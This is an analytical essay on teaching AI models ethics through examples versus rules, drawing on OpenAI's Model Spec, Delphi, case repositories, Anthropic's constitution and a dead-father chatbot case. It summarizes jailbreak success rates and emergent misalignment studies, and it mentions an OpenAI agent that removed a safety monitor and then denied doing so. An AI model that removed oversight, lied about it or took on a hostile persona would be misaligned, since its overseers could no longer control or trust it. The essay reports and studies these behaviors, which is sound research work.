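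One kind of jailbreak succeeded against LLaMA-3-8B 38% of the time after training with detailed rules and 30% after training with cases. Against the other model, Deepthought-8B, the rates were nearly the same, at 80% and 79%. A second kind of jailbreak also succeeded less often after training with cases, by 3 percentage points for LLaMA and 9 for Deepthought. Training with cases also reduced the models' helpfulness on harmless requests less than training with rules did. Jin and colleagues think that long lists of rules led the models to match requests mechanically against the list and miss dangers that weren't on it.

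The experiment is about refusing harmful requests, where the right verdict is usually obvious. The version with cases still had a short principle, and both versions included written reasoning, so the experiment doesn't test examples against principles. Its findings are therefore compatible with the Anthropic results, in which demonstrations also worked much better once they contained reasons.

If OpenAI trains on the example pairs printed in the Model Spec, these experiments give it a reason to write labels that explain more fully why a response is a violation. The missing explanations would matter less under deliberative alignment, where a model works out the reasoning from the surrounding text.

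Examples can convey a general idea without stating it. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) describes models that played an ordinary person talking with a counselor. Their training text contained reactions that fit a belief such as "I am worthless". When the models answered a questionnaire as a normal assistant or in no role at all, 44% to 88% of the shift toward the belief remained. Models with this belief also became less likely to state a need of their own. The paper reports no change in their willingness to help with harmful requests. The finding concerns self-image rather than morality, but it is evidence that models can learn more than the surface of their examples.

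### Narrow examples with broad effects

Examples can also teach a model far more than anyone intended. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write code with security holes and found that it then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives their rates for such answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

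Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, because the stated purpose changed what the model learned. The Spec's two examples about the volume of a bomb similarly depend on purpose.

One explanation is that the model treats bad code as evidence about its author and takes on that author's character everywhere. Another is that training changes whatever helps with the code, and some of those changes happen to affect other behavior. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tests these ideas on one open model. It identifies an internal pattern that existed before any fine-tuning. Blocking this pattern during fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to an untouched model raised them to as much as 45.4%. This suggests that the examples bring out a character the model could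 already play. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still considers the cause an open question, because researchers have supported the rival explanations with different models and data.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both very large. Stopping training earlier usually prevented it while preserving over 90% of performance on the intended task.

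These findings concern behavior in general, but they bear on the Spec's many examples against moralizing. A model trained on those examples might stop preaching, but it might also infer that it is the sort of assistant that doesn't care about harm. The written principles around the examples explain that OpenAI wants respect for users, not indifference. Including that explanation in the training could prevent the mistaken inference, much as the security course did.

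### Delphi

The largest attempt to teach a model morality from examples was Delphi. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and several universities presented it in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) and described it more fully in a journal four years later. Delphi learned from 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations, which the researchers compiled from existing collections and named the Commonsense Norm Bank. The judgments came from people recruited online, most of whom were educated white Americans.

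Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) report in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* that Delphi matched people's verdicts on 92.8% of cases kept out of its training. GPT-4 matched 79.5% without special preparation. GPT-3 matched 60.2%, or 82.8% with some examples in its prompt.

Delphi's answers depended on the circumstances as well as the act. It labeled killing a bear wrong, killing one to save a child okay, and killing one to please a child wrong. Like Guarini's much smaller networks, it learned to handle features whose significance depends on context, although nobody had given it a principle about bears or children.

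Delphi also needed surprisingly few examples, reaching 86.9% with only 0.1% of the training set, or fewer than 2,000 judgments. That is still about ten times the number of examples in the Spec, and Delphi started from a model that already had considerable common sense. Training on a set that included acts in context, such as speaking loudly in a library, gave better results than training only on bare acts, such as speaking, even though the mixed set was one-seventh the size. This fits the arithmetic of precedents, under which examples with considerations on both sides are also more useful.

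The 92.8% figure probably overstates how well Delphi would do on truly new moral questions, because the test cases came from the same collection as the training cases. Jiang and colleagues also found that Delphi had pervasive biases and little awareness of other cultures. Following Rawls, they want to combine patterns learned from people's judgments with principles of justice that can correct shared prejudices.

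A more basic objection is that a model can agree with most people and still be wrong. The researchers called Delphi a descriptive model, meaning it predicts what people think. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) replies that a system that answers moral questions can't avoid creating and reinforcing norms, whatever its makers intend. That seems correct, at least for a public system that answers "can I do this?" with "it's okay". The problem extends beyond Delphi. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the ethical competence of language models and found they focus mainly on whether a model matches human judgments on carefully chosen scenarios.

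OpenAI avoids this confusion because it presents the Spec's verdicts as the behavior it wants, not as a summary of public opinion. But if a model reproduced every verdict, it would still be unclear whether the model had learned the reasons behind them.

### Case repositories

Delphi's judgments are short and come without reasons. In *Case Repositories*, Feng and colleagues proposed a smaller, more carefully organized collection. They tried out parts of the proposal on what sort of answer an AI model should give to someone with a legal problem, which is closer to professional ethics than to morality in general.

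The researchers began with 33 questions, many of them from a legal advice forum on Reddit. In August 2023 they held six online workshops with 20 legal experts, including two law students and lawyers from the US and the UK. The experts saw five types of answer: a warning about a policy violation, a refusal with advice to see a professional, a general answer, a specific answer with legal facts, and a follow-up question. They discussed which types were appropriate and which features of the case affected that judgment.

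One question came from the owner of a mobile game company that sells its users' data and wants a legal strategy. The experts wanted to know where the company operates, whether any players are minors, and whether its advertisers also collect data. GPT-4 then wrote variations on the case in which the advertisers collect no data, collect data but don't share it with the company, or collect data and share it.

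This is almost exactly a casuist's series, and the experts' questions supply the list of factors that Horty's models require. In the last step, members of the public rate how appropriate and harmful each type of answer is, and they can also edit the cases. Feng and colleagues think that cases on which people have no firm view make poor precedents, and they were still working out when a repository would have enough judgments.

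They offer the repository as a complement to written principles and didn't train a model on it. A related proposal from the same year, *Case Law Grounding* (2023), has a person or a language model find similar past cases, choose the relevant precedents and then decide, so the cases guide the decision without retraining. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) suggests using precedents in training, as anchoring examples that show a model how to apply a principle such as fairness in new situations.

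Experimental results are harder to find than proposals. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) presents more specific guidance for models as a theoretical benefit of using cases. The experiment by Jin and colleagues comes closest to testing this, but its cases were about refusing harmful requests, which the experts in Feng's workshops would hardly have needed to discuss.

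## What a model should do when no example fits

Any collection of cases, even one as large as Delphi's, leaves out most of what people will eventually ask. OpenAI expects this and gives its models several instructions for questions that neither a principle nor an example clearly covers. These instructions are more helpful when it is unclear what the user is asking for than when it is unclear what is morally right.

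### The rules for unclear cases

The most general of these instructions is the root-level principle about the letter and spirit of instructions. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI tells the model to look for the intention behind the wording and to resolve ambiguities by considering what the higher authority and the overall purpose of the situation imply. OpenAI also limits how far the model may take this. If a user is having trouble with a peer, the model can suggest ways to approach that person but must never message them on its own initiative. The model may use OpenAI's aim of benefiting humanity to interpret a principle in the Spec, but may not adopt that aim as its own goal.

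OpenAI falls back on the preamble's three goals to settle any remaining doubts, but in the overview of the same edition it calls its overarching goals "too broad to dictate specific actions in complex scenarios" where they might conflict. A model can use them to rule out an eccentric interpretation of a principle, but rarely to choose between two sensible ones.

The rubrics are more specific. One ranks answers under uncertainty from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. This works well when anyone can look up the answer, as with the population of Paraguay. Contested moral questions can't be settled that way, so for them the ranking does little more than discourage the model from sounding surer than it is.

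Other defaults fill in what users leave unstated. The model should assume that a user wants roughly what an average, reasonable person would want, means well, and has a weak preference for kindness, truth and human flourishing. If those assumptions aren't enough, the model should weigh how bad a wrong guess would be against the nuisance of asking. If a user asks about colleges in Rochester, it should assume the city in New York and mention the assumption. If a user asks for a Valentine's card for their husband, it should ask for details, because a generic card would be nearly useless. But it may not ask about users' intentions in order to decide whether to refuse them.

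As a last resort, when two root-level principles conflict, the model should default to inaction. That works for prohibitions, but the root level also includes a duty to try to prevent imminent harm. Suppose a company mentions in its confidential instructions that one of its heaters can catch fire, and a customer asks whether to leave that heater on overnight. The duty to protect the customer conflicts with the duty to keep the instructions confidential, and silence could be the most dangerous response. A good model would look for an answer that satisfies both, such as advising the customer never to leave any heater on unattended.

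The inaction rule probably remains after the October 2026 reorganization, since Mowshowitz found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. The new edition also discusses the letter and spirit of instructions at greater length. Mowshowitz reports that the model should cover every plausible meaning of an ambiguous request if it can, and check with people who might not endorse their own request on reflection.

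### Why OpenAI reorganized the Spec

OpenAI says it made the October 2026 reorganization because its models are smarter and take more consequential actions, so interpreting specific instructions is no longer enough. The models also need to understand what people intend and value, so that they can judge well where no instruction clearly applies and still respect people's wishes and accept their oversight. A Taiwanese news report, *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (林, 2026), adds that OpenAI wants sound decisions even when the model's understanding of people is incomplete, and calls the update a first step toward making the thinking behind those decisions clearer.

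In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that it didn't expect explicit rules ever to capture everything that matters about a model's behavior. It argued that as systems become more autonomous, trust will depend more on skills and dispositions, such as communicating uncertainty well and reasoning well about human values in context. But it also argued that ambiguity causes bigger problems as models become more capable, which is a reason to write more down.

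The new text describes two ways a model can fail. A model that follows instructions only literally is least useful "in the cases its users or governors did not fully anticipate." A model that privately decides what someone really wants substitutes its own judgment for theirs and risks paternalism. In the angry email example, OpenAI tries to avoid both by having the model mention that the sender might regret the email and leave the decision to them. The text applies the same approach to instructions from developers and from OpenAI, including those in the Spec.

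The new edition probably shifts weight from examples to values for questions that the text doesn't cover, because a model with no other guidance now has five named values to reason from. Much less has changed for questions that the text does cover, since the new edition still has ranked principles and examples. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI has also been exploring new training methods to help models learn the values, with results to follow.

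The values also get much of their meaning from examples. Hardly anyone opposes care or human agency, and the five values often conflict, as Mowshowitz points out. A reader learns more about how much care should restrain agency from the example of a user who orders a lava cake after swearing off sweets than from the words "care" and "agency".

### A chatbot of a dead father

Suppose a man's father died a year ago. The man has built a chatbot from his father's text messages and talks to it most evenings. His sister wants him to shut it down, and he asks an OpenAI model whether he should.

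The October 2025 edition has no example about imitating a dead person in its sections on relationships, mental health, privacy, honesty and contested moral questions, where one would expect one, though four examples are fairly similar.

| Example | The response OpenAI wants | What it supports here | An important difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user asks whether to break up with a boyfriend | Only the user can decide; the model asks when things began to change | Leaving the decision to the man | The sister has lost the same father |
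| A user feels like giving up on all their friends | Sympathy, a warning about loneliness, and a suggestion to tell the friends how they feel | Encouraging him to talk to his sister | He hasn't said that he is withdrawing from anyone |
| A user has romantic feelings for the model | The feelings are okay if they don't affect real-life relationships | Keeping the chatbot, on a condition | The chatbot is already straining a relationship |
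| A user asks whether to adopt a dog or go to a breeder | The advantages of each, without a verdict | Describing both sides | Nobody in the user's life objects |

The sister's objection counts against approving of the chatbot and against treating the choice as the man's alone. None of the four examples contains that factor, so under Horty's rules OpenAI could decide the case either way without contradicting itself.

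No firm rule in the Model Spec stops the model from discussing the chatbot. One would apply if the man asked an OpenAI model to speak in his father's voice, because the model may use only its preset voices. To answer the question he did ask, the model first has to decide what kind of question it is. OpenAI wants the model to talk casually about personal preferences, offer a range of perspectives on moral questions, and be supportive about mental health without diagnosing. The man's question could be any of these, and the Spec doesn't settle which. It seems best to treat it as a moral question from someone who is grieving.

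On that reading, the model would express sympathy, describe how the chatbot may be helping him and how it hurts his sister, and ask whether she ever has to see it. It would then help him prepare to talk to her, since OpenAI wants the model to help users make their own decisions. It could also point out that he can switch the chatbot off for a month and keep the messages. OpenAI's preference for reversible steps covers the model's own actions, so applying it to advice about the man's actions goes beyond the text.

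The largest gap in the guidance concerns the sister. The model should consider third parties' plausible goals, but only to interpret instructions, and OpenAI doesn't say how much those goals count against the user's wishes. It is also unclear from OpenAI's privacy rule whether the dead have any claim to privacy. Even with the five values, the model has to decide for itself how to weigh the man's wishes against his sister's. Human agency is a reason to let the man grieve in his own way, but care requires attention to everyone affected. Faithfulness to human intent doesn't help much, because the man hasn't made up his mind.

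The model also has to avoid siding with whoever is in the conversation. The man probably hopes to hear that he can keep the chatbot, and his sister isn't there to answer. 林 reports that users can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but that the model shouldn't adopt one on a guess that they would like it.

If the man wrote that his father was still alive inside the chatbot, the root-level rule on delusions would apply, and the model should affirm his feelings without affirming the groundless belief. But plenty of sane people say good night to a photograph of someone who has died, so the model has to judge for itself whether a message reflects ordinary grief or a delusion.

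A casuist judging a chatbot that imitates a dead relative would look for clear cases of acceptable and unacceptable conduct. A widow may surely keep her husband's last voicemail and listen to it alone, even if her son finds this morbid. It would surely be wrong for a man to use an imitation of his father to send messages to his sister after she has begged him to stop. Choosing these cases already involves judgment, since someone who started from forged letters would view the chatbot much less favorably.

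The casuist would then ask about the circumstances. If the man uses the chatbot by himself, the case resembles the voicemail, with the important difference that the chatbot writes sentences the father never wrote. The maxim that people may mourn in their own way supports the man, the maxim that one shouldn't put words in another person's mouth supports his sister, and no text ranks the two.

A reasonable casuist might conclude that the son may keep the chatbot for now, as long as he uses it in private and never quotes it to his sister as if their father had spoken. The casuist would call this opinion probable, and would withdraw it if the father had said he would hate such a thing or if the chatbot had begun telling the son what to do with the inheritance.

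A particularist would not assume that each of these features counts the same way here as elsewhere. Comfort is normally a reason to do something, but the comfort the man gets from the chatbot could be a reason to stop if it lets him avoid the one living person who misses his father as much as he does. The sister's distress is normally a reason to stop, but it might count for much less if she had been estranged from their father and couldn't bear to hear anyone speak of him fondly.

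So the particularist can't give a verdict on the case as described. They would want to hear about this family, and after hearing enough might say with some confidence that he should end it. They would rely on judgment alone to decide how each feature counts, whereas the casuist relied on it mainly to choose the paradigms and rank the maxims. This method is difficult for a chatbot, which has only what one grieving man has typed.

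All three approaches would probably lead to a similar first reply, with sympathy, a question about how he uses the chatbot, and encouragement to talk to his sister. They differ if he answers and then writes, "But what do *you* think I should do?" The casuist has an answer with conditions, and the particularist may have an answer by then. Under the Spec, the model has to decide whether this counts as an explicit request that overrides its default neutrality. In the nearest example, a user insists that the model pick a side in a debate, and the compliant response flips an imaginary coin. Flipping a coin for a man asking about his dead father would be cruel, and the model has to recognize that without being told.

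### Anthropic's constitution on the same point

Anthropic published its current approach in January 2026 as a constitution for Claude. Anthropic generally prefers cultivating good values and judgment to imposing strict rules, explains the rules it does impose, and keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions. Where the constitution needs interpretation, Anthropic wants Claude to choose the reading that makes the document most coherent, taking into account the text, the explanations, Anthropic's views about particular cases and its broader intentions.

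Both companies thus ask their models to interpret a text in light of its purpose. A model trained on Anthropic's constitution has more explained reasons that it can apply to the case of the dead father, and fewer defaults that would stop it from giving the user a frank opinion. OpenAI's default neutrality would make its model more reluctant to give one unless the user asked. Neither text specifies how much weight the model should give the sister.

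Observers disagree about whether OpenAI and Anthropic are converging. 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), which draws on a Reuters story, describes OpenAI's five values as an echo of Anthropic's approach. Mowshowitz thinks the contrast has, if anything, widened, because the Spec still consists of duties and rules of action while Anthropic emphasizes character and virtue. Mowshowitz has the better evidence, having compared the two editions of the Spec in detail. But the news report is right about the stated aim, since OpenAI now justifies its reorganization by saying that nobody can foresee every situation, which is the usual argument for relying on judgment.

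The case for Anthropic's approach begins with that fact. Rules fail in situations that the people who wrote them didn't imagine, and a model may also learn something unwanted from following them there. Anthropic gives the example of a rule to recommend professional help whenever someone raises an emotional topic. A model that followed this rule even when it didn't help the person might come to see itself as caring more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. The man with the chatbot is the sort of user who would get that recommendation. Experiments by Kutasov and colleagues also support this approach, since training on explained reasons worked far better than training on good conduct alone. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Mowshowitz went further, arguing that a purely rule-based approach to alignment seems doomed once models become capable enough.

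The case for OpenAI's approach is that rules are predictable, and people can check whether a model has followed them and argue about them before the model acts. The quality of a judgment depends on the model making it. Constantin notes that a week before the reorganization, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

Another reason for caution is that a model answers many people. If a grieving man asks whether to keep his chatbot, a friend's advice affects only his family, but giving the same opinion to everyone who asks a model would in effect set a policy, which nobody has debated, on how people should mourn.

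The case for using judgment on the man's question seems stronger the more tentative the advice is and the more easily he can change course later. Nobody could write a good rule for such families yet, because too little is known about how these chatbots affect people over several years. Rules are better for weapons or the oversight of AI systems, where one mistake could be disastrous and many users will try to argue for an exception, and Anthropic has such rules too. The companies differ mainly over the many cases in between.

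### How an unsettled question becomes an example

OpenAI can settle the man's question for later users by revising the Spec. According to the March 2026 post, the usual reasons for an update are public confusion or complaints, problems employees find during development and testing, changes in OpenAI's policies, and new capabilities or products. Chatbots of the dead could come to OpenAI's attention in any of these ways. For example, two siblings might post screenshots in which the same model told one to keep the chatbot and the other to end it.

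OpenAI's compliance tests could reveal the gap sooner. OpenAI notes that the rubrics that help the grader also make it possible to check where its models already interpret the Spec as intended without them. If removing the rubric changed the grader's verdict on a prompt, the Spec's text might well be unclear on that point.

An employee could then propose an example, and its usefulness would depend on which facts OpenAI included. Approving of a chatbot that the sister merely finds odd would settle little. If she is distressed by it but never has to see it, approval would settle the easier cases too. A second example, in which the chatbot sends her messages, would show where approval ends. The internal review might also produce an accompanying principle, such as one on how to weigh the wishes of relatives who aren't in the conversation. OpenAI would then train new models to follow the text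 and test them.

The August 2026 edition shows this process on a related subject. OpenAI says in the release notes that it clarified the principles on appropriate relational interactions for teenagers and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Similarly, the October 2025 edition added examples for adults about loneliness and romantic feelings, which are two of the closest precedents for the man with the chatbot. A model facing his case a year and a half earlier would have had even less guidance.

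The drawback is that models keep answering questions in the meantime. OpenAI has revised the Spec about every four months on average, and training can lag behind the text. If the man deletes the chatbot and his father's messages because a model told him to, adding a better example six months later won't restore them. This is the strongest reason for a model without guidance to prefer advice whose effects people can undo.

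OpenAI could add verdicts sooner by revising the Model Spec more often, but it also wants to avoid an "unstable moving target". A verdict written in response to the first public complaint might be worse than none, since readers would extend it to cases OpenAI had never considered.

Improvised answers can also influence the text that replaces them. OpenAI treats a mismatch between the Spec and a model's trained behavior as a serious bug, but it may fix it by changing either one. If its models had told people for a year to keep such chatbots and few users had complained, the employees who wrote the new example might well have marked that answer as compliant. The sisters would have had little chance to object, because most of them would never have seen the conversations. OpenAI is asking the public where it disagrees with the balance in the new edition, which gives such relatives one way to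 object.
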